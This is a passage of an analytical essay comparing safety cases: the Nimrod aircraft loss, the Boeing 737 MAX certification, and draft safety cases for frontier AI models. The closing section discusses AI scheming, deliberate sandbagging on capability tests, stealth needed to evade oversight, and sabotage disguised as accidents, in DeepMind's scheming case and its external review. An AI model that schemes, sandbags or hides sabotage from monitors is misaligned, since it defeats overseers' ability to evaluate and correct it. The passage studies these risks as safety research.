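By 2004, the Nimrod's design had also changed since the early part of the record. In about 1969 its original manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct, which carries hot air between the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack, which provides extra cooling and takes hot air from the same system. In about 1989 it installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling. Haddon-Cave found that each change had introduced a design flaw that played a crucial part in the loss.

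The RAF also flew the Nimrod much harder from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The ministry kept postponing the fleet's retirement, partly because the replacement was late, so the aircraft grew older and harder to maintain. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft generally described the aircraft as they were designed and ignored their deterioration.

The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, where the fleet was based, knew the operating context best, but none of them helped draw up the safety case and very few knew that it existed. Sir Clive Loader, the RAF commander who commented on the Board of Inquiry's report, insisted that any review of the safety case must include them. He said they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

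### Three organisations and their roles

Krabbe's list requires the parties to agree on who defends each claim and who questions it. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case, and their roles overlapped.

| Organisation | Part in the safety case | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote phases 1 and 2 | Rushed the work, made many errors, and hid how much remained unresolved |
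| Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the fleet's support for the ministry | Commissioned and accepted phases 1 and 2, then carried out phase 3 | Left the task to a fairly junior person without proper supervision, and did not read the reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Never clarified its role, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

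BAE was assessing modifications that British Aerospace, its predecessor, had designed, so it had some reason not to find fault with them. The project team began as the reviewer of BAE's work but became a proponent of the safety case when it took over phase 3. That left QinetiQ as the only organisation whose sole job was to question the case, and it never established what that job involved. The project team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

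This arrangement made it easy for each organisation to assume another had done the checking. The project team could point to the manufacturer's expertise and QinetiQ's approval, although that approval added no information. Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team had "outsourced its thinking".

### How the work was accepted

In a hazard analysis, engineers normally categorise each hazard by likelihood and severity, and close it once they have evidence that it is under control. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air ducts, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE made only vague recommendations for further work.

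At least one of the decisive meetings took place that August. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the coroner's inquest that the hazards were identified and categorised then, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Haddon-Cave refers to several handover meetings during the year. BAE's staff gave the impression that they had completed the task properly and that the customer could sign it off. They deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

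The project team and QinetiQ had BAE's reports, so they could have found the gaps without relying on BAE to point them out. Reading the reports and counting the open hazards would have been enough to stop the sign-off.

The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct of the type covered by H73 ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still four months from completion, and a reopening rule like the one the trolley's board needed would have sent H73 back for assessment after the rupture, whatever its category. The safety case was completed with the fire risk unresolved.

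The parties lacked a shared test for when the work was finished. If they had agreed in advance that no hazard could remain open, BAE would have failed that test in 2004, but the project team could have met it just by assigning categories, as it did with H73. The test also needed to specify what evidence closes a hazard. The ministry seems to have had a standard on paper, since its rules of September 2002 reportedly explained "tolerably safe" as meeting the safety targets and showing that risk was as low as reasonably practicable. To apply this to H73, someone would have had to estimate how often fuel might reach the pipe and explain why the bay needed no fire suppression. The finished safety case did not address the missing fire suppression.

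Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if his team had known then what it knew by 2008. The argument about the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard continued after the crash. The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs, but Haddon-Cave rejected this because he thought the coroner had misunderstood the standard.

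### Testing the explanation

Haddon-Cave wrote that if the organisations had drawn up the safety case with proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and the crash would not have happened. This seems likely for the hot-air ducts, since the safety case already listed that hazard and the organisations only had to assess it. It is less certain for the refuelling overflow, which he identified as the probable cause with the help of evidence that emerged after the accident.

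Even if the claim is right, it concerns the quality of the safety case, and unstated assumptions are only one possible reason for its poor quality. Haddon-Cave also blamed cost cuts and reorganisation. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. A report on the Nimrod from the same year had warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. He thought financial targets had displaced safety as the main priority, which made it harder for the project team to do its job.

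The cuts explain some of the project team's behaviour, but they do not directly explain why BAE and QinetiQ, two companies outside the ministry, also did poor work. The critical website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the decline in airworthiness to a 1987 RAF supply policy that took effect in January 1988, and argues that Haddon-Cave had the evidence for this. The site is one-sided, but if its dates are correct, the decline began about ten years before the cuts he emphasised.

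Weak management and poor engineering caused a good deal of the failure, and agreeing on starting points could not have prevented this because people ignored rules that already existed. QinetiQ signed off without reading the reports, which broke existing regulations and standards. The project team did not follow its own safety management plan. BAE's staff concealed unfinished work from their customer. Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two successive chiefs of defence logistics.

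The assumption that the aircraft was safe explains why three organisations with different managers, budgets and interests all neglected the same work, which the other causes do not. People who believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to read a long report confirming it, and an open hazard looks to them like unfinished paperwork. Still, witnesses questioned after an accident have an incentive to say that everyone believed the aircraft was safe, because that sounds better than admitting they had not read the reports.

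Another difficulty is that these faults were common, yet most of the aircraft concerned did not explode. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and a tendency to argue that a system is safe without asking what might make it unsafe. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision had already heard similar complaints about railways. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told it that auditors checked whether companies complied with an accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. A bad safety case leads to disaster only when the system has a serious hazard that the case misses. Inexperience may also have contributed, since the armed forces had only adopted safety cases in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

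On balance, the shared belief that the Nimrod was safe explains why nobody looked hard for a fire hazard better than it explains why people approved documents they had not read. If BAE had listed "The Nimrod is safe because it has flown for 30 years" among its assumptions, a reviewer who read the report would have had an obvious reason to question it, but the statement would not have helped a reviewer who never opened the report.

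### The proposal for risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep the idea of a safety case but rename it a "risk case", to show that its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise risk case for its whole life, supported by a single risk register. The regulator or the armed services would write it in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. It would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED).

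He drew on advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who thought that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and say where more work is needed. In a safety case of this kind, an unresolved hazard belongs in the document, along with the name of whoever accepts it, whereas an author arguing that the aircraft is safe would see the same hazard as an embarrassment to remove.

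The new name did not catch on. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying, as Haddon-Cave had recommended, but the regulator still requires an "Air System Safety Case". It defines this as a structured argument that an air system "is safe for a given application", which is close to the wording he wanted to abandon. In 2017 Haddon-Cave told the nuclear industry that "Safety Cases are here to stay" and called them invaluable when used properly. His criticisms have had more lasting influence. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, for example, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings.

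The ministry also departed from his recommendation that the regulator own the risk case. Under the current system, the people accountable for the risk to life from operating an aircraft must use the safety case to show how they manage that risk. This seems better, because a regulator that owned the case would have to judge its own argument, much as the Nimrod project team did in phase 3.

### Who now agrees the context, and when

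The Military Aviation Authority sets the current requirement in Regulatory Article 1205 and explains it in the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The manual divides a safety case into five parts: context, managed hazards, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case, and an effective system for managing air safety. The manual also includes a checklist for the operating context.

The regulator treats context as a particular problem for the armed forces. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline can each make a separate safety argument, because the operating setting is stable and well understood. Military aircraft are used in much more varied ways, and some of their tasks are inherently dangerous, so the arguments have to be combined in one safety case.

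The regulator commissioned the research behind these rules because the old problems had persisted. It had found that people used the term "safety case" inconsistently and that many cases were stores of evidence without a clear argument connecting them. Equipment teams often still managed the safety cases. When a team left the argument until late, the RAF or another operator often had to restrict how it used the new aircraft. In October 2016, Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities, recommended including safety requirements in aircraft purchases from the start, extending the rules to the staff who plan new capabilities, and having the regulator endorse the safety case at key programme milestones and again before it registers the aircraft.

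The Military Aviation Authority accepted the recommendations and incorporated them where it considered them appropriate. A named individual, the senior responsible owner, has duties under the article while a programme is developing or buying an aircraft. The programme's sponsor carries out those duties until someone fills the post. The regulator's endorsement resembles the early agreement that Kelly hoped developers would get on a preliminary safety case, but is more formal. The MOD's general guidance on safety cases has a separate heading for reviewing and approving factual assumptions.

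Milestones of this kind suit new aircraft better than old ones. By 2001 the Nimrod had been in service for over three decades, so an endorsement before registration would have come far too early to cover its later modifications. For older aircraft, it matters a great deal whether someone reviews the context when the use changes. AAPWG, an official working group on ageing aircraft, advises that after a modification or long service the operator will probably need a zonal hazard analysis of the whole aircraft. This analysis checks each compartment for ways neighbouring systems could endanger each other, such as a fuel coupling beside a hot pipe.

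The RAF continues to build on old designs. In November 2025 a safety consultant lectured on the safety case for the RAF's new Chinook H-47 Extended Range helicopter, which the announcement by HAW Hamburg (2025) called "a new, but 60-year-old capability". The lecture was to cover how to bring in new technology without asking everyone to start from scratch. That requires deciding how much of the helicopter's record still applies.

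## The Boeing 737 MAX and its assumption about pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has a written rule for deciding how much of an old aircraft's approval carries over to a new version. Boeing used it for the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner first approved in 1967, and the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software pushed the nose down because of a wrong sensor reading. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that the pilots would deal with this within seconds.

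Two official reports examine that assumption. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The FAA also invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff in a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

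### Settling the rules for a changed aircraft

The FAA and a manufacturer first agree on the certification basis, the list of regulations that the design must meet. A new design must meet the latest version of every regulation. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that changes an old design must meet the latest regulations for whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. It may propose an older version of a regulation in three cases: the change is not significant, the change does not affect that part of the aircraft, or compliance with the latest version would be impractical or add little to safety.

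The MAX's certification basis therefore combined regulations dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied, with some later ones that Boeing volunteered to meet. It listed exceptions to about 40 regulations. JATR found that Boeing justified exceptions by arguing that the MAX was similar to the previous 737 and that differences between the two could confuse pilots. This assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the older model. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

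When the two sides need to settle a point, they write an issue paper, which records the manufacturer's position and the FAA's response. The FAA cannot issue the certificate until every issue paper is closed. In one, the FAA worried that many small differences between the two 737 models might together call for more pilot training than Boeing planned. Boeing answered that counting differences cumulatively had no precedent and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

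The parties also need to agree on a means of compliance, a way of showing that the design meets each regulation. The FAA publishes acceptable means in advisory circulars. Boeing used parts of several circulars to show that the MAX's systems were safe, but followed none completely. JATR found no formal record of which sections applied.

The FAA also delegates much of the checking. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees approve documents on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

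### A new function and its hazard class

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose further up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. It activated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, and it used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

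Boeing then had to assess what would happen if MCAS did this when it should not. American practice sorts failures into four classes (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic), with stricter equipment requirements for higher classes. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload and should be rare.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure as hazardous in flying conditions that an airliner seldom enters, and the probability of a failure in those conditions could not exceed 1 in 10 million. Boeing's assessment multiplied the chance that the system failed by the chance that the aircraft was in those conditions, which it took to be 1 in 1,000. The system's own probability of failure could therefore be as high as 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure came from a flight-test circular, and in JATR's view it was meant for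 choosing which manoeuvres to fly, so Boeing was using it for a purpose that nobody had expressly agreed.

### Four seconds

Both classes depended on what the pilots would do. According to NTSB, Boeing made four assumptions about them, which it used for all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
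- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the force on the control column, for example by re-trimming.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions matched the regulations and an FAA circular, so Boeing and the FAA both accepted them as starting points. The numbers also came from FAA guidance, under which test pilots allow for the time an ordinary pilot needs, often 1 second to notice a fault and 3 seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move a little over 1 degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

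JATR found no studies that supported the four seconds. The figure dates back at least to 1968 guidance on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than the times in the guidance, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its figure only if it assumed that pilots would notice a fault in less than one second.

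Boeing tested pilots' response in a flight simulator. It made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, up to the software's limit, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavy. But the simulator did not reproduce the failure that would cause the movement, a false angle-of-attack reading, which also sets off a stall warning and makes the two pilots' instruments disagree. The hospital that tested its trolley on a dummy made a similar mistake by testing the right action in circumstances that differed from real use.

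### The larger movement

Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in a single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The new limit made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. The table uses an assumed rate of 0.27 degrees a second for MCAS's movement of the stabilizer under both limits.

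| Time until the pilot responds | Movement under the 0.6-degree limit | Movement under the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds (the assumption) | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, the software stopped by itself after about two seconds, so it made little difference whether the pilot took four seconds or ten. The new limit made the four-second response essential, because a slower pilot faced more than twice the movement that Boeing had counted on.

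Boeing reassessed the hazard by having its pilots try the new version in a motion simulator, and kept its classification as major. But the written safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any revision after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update.

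Boeing also concluded that several unwanted movements were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the aircraft to trim after each. This conclusion relied on the same assumption about pilots. If a crew reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five movements, as far as after one movement with no correction.

### What reached the FAA

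Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the increase, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which summarises a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that, according to the same timeline, the FAA's flight-test workers knew of the wider range. But the engineers responsible for certification and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News.

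The documents that did reach the FAA were of little help. Many were revisions of papers for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. The FAA had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated that review to Boeing's unit.

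Of the reviewers, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need knew the least about MCAS. An early draft of the pilots' operating manual described the function, but someone removed the description around the beginning of 2016. No formal process required the specialists concerned to agree to the removal. The board therefore judged MCAS without fully knowing about it, and most pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

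There was no issue paper on MCAS. JATR thinks the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had understood the function, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way to change how heavy the control column felt. Boeing's engineers did not consider it novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version. The written agreements therefore covered pilot training, old regulations and development methods, but not the assumption behind the hazard class.

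### Three flights with the same fault

Lion Air had warning of the malfunction from the flight before its crash. On that flight and both accident flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor read much higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS began moving the stabilizer once the crew retracted the flaps.

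| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20 degrees higher | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim and finished the flight with the hand wheel | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20 degrees higher | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
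| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59 degrees higher | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then switched off the electric trim with the aircraft still out of trim | Crashed, killing 157 |

The first movement lasted nine or ten seconds on each flight, about as long as the software takes to reach 2.5 degrees. The Ethiopian captain began to re-trim about 12 seconds after it started, three times as long as Boeing had assumed. He may have noticed the movement earlier, while pulling on the column. None of the three crews ignored the problem. The pilots who landed safely worked through three emergency checklists and switched the electric trim off, then on again, then off for good when the movement came back.

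The assumption about normal controls also proved partly wrong. After switching off the electric trim, a crew has to turn a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft speeds up and gets further out of trim. The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs shortly before the crash, which suggests that somebody had switched the trim back on. MCAS then moved the stabilizer once more.

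In November 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Pilots now had much better information, but the aircraft's safety still depended on them responding correctly and quickly. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash.

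### Three faults that need different remedies

The reports support three explanations for the MAX affair, and each could have been true without the others. People often describe it as one failure, either of Boeing's honesty or of the FAA's competence.

Boeing was entitled to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds and re-trim immediately, since both assumptions came from FAA guidance, but nobody had tested them. JATR's chairman acknowledged that the standards on pilot response had served the industry well for decades, as airliners became extremely safe. But that record is weak evidence of how pilots would respond to a function they had not been told about while several alarms were sounding. In a statement printed by the trade journal AJOT, two senior Republicans in the House of Representatives said that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions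 needed re-evaluation. That is a fair account of this fault. More honesty on either side would not have fixed it, because finding it required testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with all the alerts sounding.

**A change that did not reopen the assumption.** Even a well-tested figure would have needed re-examining in March 2016, when the design began to depend on it. Boeing did a partial reassessment in a simulator but reused the assumption it should have questioned. The Changed Product Rule made this omission easier because it covers only changes and whatever they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors could now trigger MCAS, but they were the same as on the older 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule gave no reason to re-examine them. JATR recommended extending the rule to cover parts that affect a change. The Nimrod's owners also left an old safety argument in place while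 its circumstances changed, though over decades rather than months.

Why the FAA lacked the information to object is disputed. In preliminary findings, the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee (2020) wrote of a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. JATR put more weight on fragmented documents, thin staffing at the FAA and layers of procedure between Boeing's delegated engineers and the agency. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

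This last claim is uncertain, because an FAA that knew everything about MCAS but kept its own four-second rule might have accepted the same hazard class. JATR argues more convincingly that an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the smaller surface that pilots move with the column. Whether it could do so depends on how far the stabilizer can travel, so a well-informed engineer could have objected without judging how fast pilots react.

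The untested assumption seems the most serious of the three problems because it made the other two look harmless. Boeing's engineers believed that pilots would quickly stop any unwanted movement, so a larger limit seemed a detail not worth reporting. But the information gap was probably the easiest to close.

### Repairs to the aircraft and the rules

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It asked the FAA to develop proper methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write them into its regulations and guidance. It also asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which action to take first, and to require manufacturers to install them.

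The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to move the stabilizer only once for each high reading. The design now relies far less on pilots responding quickly, which is a sounder fix than estimating their reaction times more accurately. But Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

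In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which has two provisions that directly address the MAX case. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

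The second provision requires the reviewer to check an assumption that previously went unexamined. However, the act defines a critical feature as one whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The severity of a failure can depend on how fast pilots respond, so the FAA may have to examine the assumption about pilots before it can tell whether the act requires it to. The duty to disclose makes this problem less serious than it was in 2016.

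The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings and helps pilots decide what to do first. Two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress lifted it for them in exchange for smaller improvements to their angle-of-attack and stall warnings. Keeping the same cockpit across the 737 family has a safety benefit, but the companies that would have paid for a new cockpit had the most to gain from the exception.

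In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, replacing requirements that an advisory group had wanted to update since the early 2000s. JATR had urged the agency to hurry. The rule deals mainly with combinations of equipment failures, including failures that nobody notices until something else breaks. It does less to address how long a pilot needs to recognise a fault.

The evidence on whether the reforms work is limited and mixed. An audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021) found that the FAA had followed its process but had not fully understood Boeing's MCAS assessments until after the first crash. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021). An expert panel set up under the 2020 act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior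 managers and other staff still had different ideas of the company's safety culture. The panel thought that a reorganisation had made retaliation against Boeing's delegated engineers less likely, though still possible.

In June 2026, DOT OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One concerns the FAA group that brings airline operations and training into certification, whose members knew least about MCAS. The other is to update the Changed Product Rule to address new technology in old designs. More than five years after the audit, the FAA had not completed that update.

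## What draft safety cases for AI models take as given

Boeing and the FAA argued from a written list of regulations, although nobody had tested some of the assumptions behind it. Researchers who draft safety cases for AI models have no comparable list, so each draft shows which starting assumptions they were willing to state and which they left to others.

The drafts concern frontier AI, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. An unchanged model can therefore leave the frontier when others overtake it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a firmer test, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act.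 A safety claim about a smaller model also counts if, for example, it concerns dangerous abilities and the developer intends a broad release.

### A sketch with a risk limit

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account may use. Purely as an illustration, they treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. ONR also uses 1 in 10 million, but as the point where inspectors stop asking for improvements, and for accidents that kill 100 or more around one site. The comparison is loose, because one AI model may serve the whole world. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broader, qualitative objectives.

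The sketch also requires the developer to write a new case once the model changes beyond set limits. The limits are a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and further training that uses roughly a tenth of the original computation. The hypothetical model took 10²⁶ operations to train, so a tenth is 10²⁵, which equals the EU's threshold. That allowance is generous, but a developer can check whether it has used it up. Boeing had no such rule when it increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

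### From attackers to test scores

A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published a much more detailed argument about one kind of risk, cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Their template is an inability argument, which holds that a model cannot do something dangerous even without any safeguards. It has five steps:

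1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For novel attacks, it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.
2. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model helps a technically minded beginner to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
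3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
4. It measures performance, either by giving people the model to work with or by letting the model attempt the puzzles itself with some human help.
5. It shows that the testers drew out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation.

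Suppose the developer tests people on 100 puzzles. Beginners with only a search engine solve 15, beginners using the model solve 33, and people with one to three years' professional experience, whom the template calls cybersecurity apprentices, solve 40. The model more than doubles the beginners' score, but they still score below the apprentices, so the developer may claim that the model provides no "uplift".

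In this example, setting the pass mark at 40 determines how much help for attackers is tolerable, although nobody has discussed tolerable risk. Goemans and colleagues leave that question to an outside party, who should already have weighed the model's benefits. They avoid a numerical risk limit because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably, and a number would suggest more rigour than the methods allow. But a developer who uses the template before anyone has set the limit will in practice set it by choosing the pass mark. The developer will also have to assume that several acceptable risks, such as those from cyberattacks and biological weapons, add up to an acceptable total, which the template marks as a claim for third parties to assess.

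The list of attackers matters as much as the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues rank seven, from a novice with $1,000 to a state that spends up to $1 billion on an operation, drawing mainly on earlier research into who might steal AI models and on advice from the institute. They define uplift as moving an attacker to a higher tier, so help that lets him launch more attacks without making him more skilled does not count. If a beginner's attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time and the model lets him launch 1,000 instead of 10, his expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 10, but he stays in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that future versions need to cover scale and frequency.

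They also suggest testing the "easiest" risk models first, since a model that cannot support basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This assumes that any model useful for harder attacks would also be useful for basic ones. But an expert might get more out of a model than a beginner does, because she knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

Third, the template needs agreement on elicitation, meaning how hard testers must work to bring out the model's abilities. If a second team trains the invented model on solved puzzles and gives it better tools, the beginners' score might rise from 33 to 44, and the same model would fail. Goemans and colleagues ask testers to put in as much effort as the attacker in question could foreseeably make. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until no known method would predictably bring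 a large gain. The effort required of testers therefore depends on which attackers are on the list. Because states may have private data on software weaknesses that no tester can match, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the pass mark cautiously low.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The authors thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They assume that weak effort by evaluators and sandbagging are the only two ways to underestimate a model, and acknowledge that they give no support for this. They also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly, and recommend that outsiders check the choice.

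### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A template has no results, so it cannot show what happens when a developer has to defend its own pass mark. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining it. The argument has two premises:

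1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The model therefore passes if it falls short on either ability. DeepMind set both levels and designed the tests. It based the level for stealth on a comparison with employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found no case studies or data to support this reasoning and regard it as an intuitive analogy.

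They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacks the stealth to cause harm in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. There was a similar doubt about the hospital trolley's dummy, but engineers can at least describe how a dummy differs from a patient.

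Much of the review concerned what DeepMind had not fixed beforehand.

| Starting point | What DeepMind stated | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Whether the case supported a real decision to deploy or was only research |
| System | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether this included tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| Operating context | "Internal deployment" | Which teams would use it, for what, and whether this meant all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
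| Duration | Models developed before the next regular test inherit the result | What behaviour would show that the case no longer held |

DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined in the safety case. It had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that, until society reaches a consensus, the company has to say what scale of harm its claim covers. To continue, they had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind's reluctance is understandable, and Goemans and colleagues made much the same choice. But a reviewer cannot test a claim without knowing what it excludes, and the reviewer's definition may not be what the proponent meant.

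Barrett and colleagues then looked for severe harms that had needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure is severe by the reviewers' own definition. Both were accidents, and a model with hostile aims might have to hide similar changes from people looking for sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that one accepted change can do severe damage under ordinary controls, and a saboteur could make a harmful change look like a mistake.

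The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its weaknesses. They said that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have rejected the case very early and asked for the missing information before continuing. This would, in effect, have returned both sides to the opening stage.

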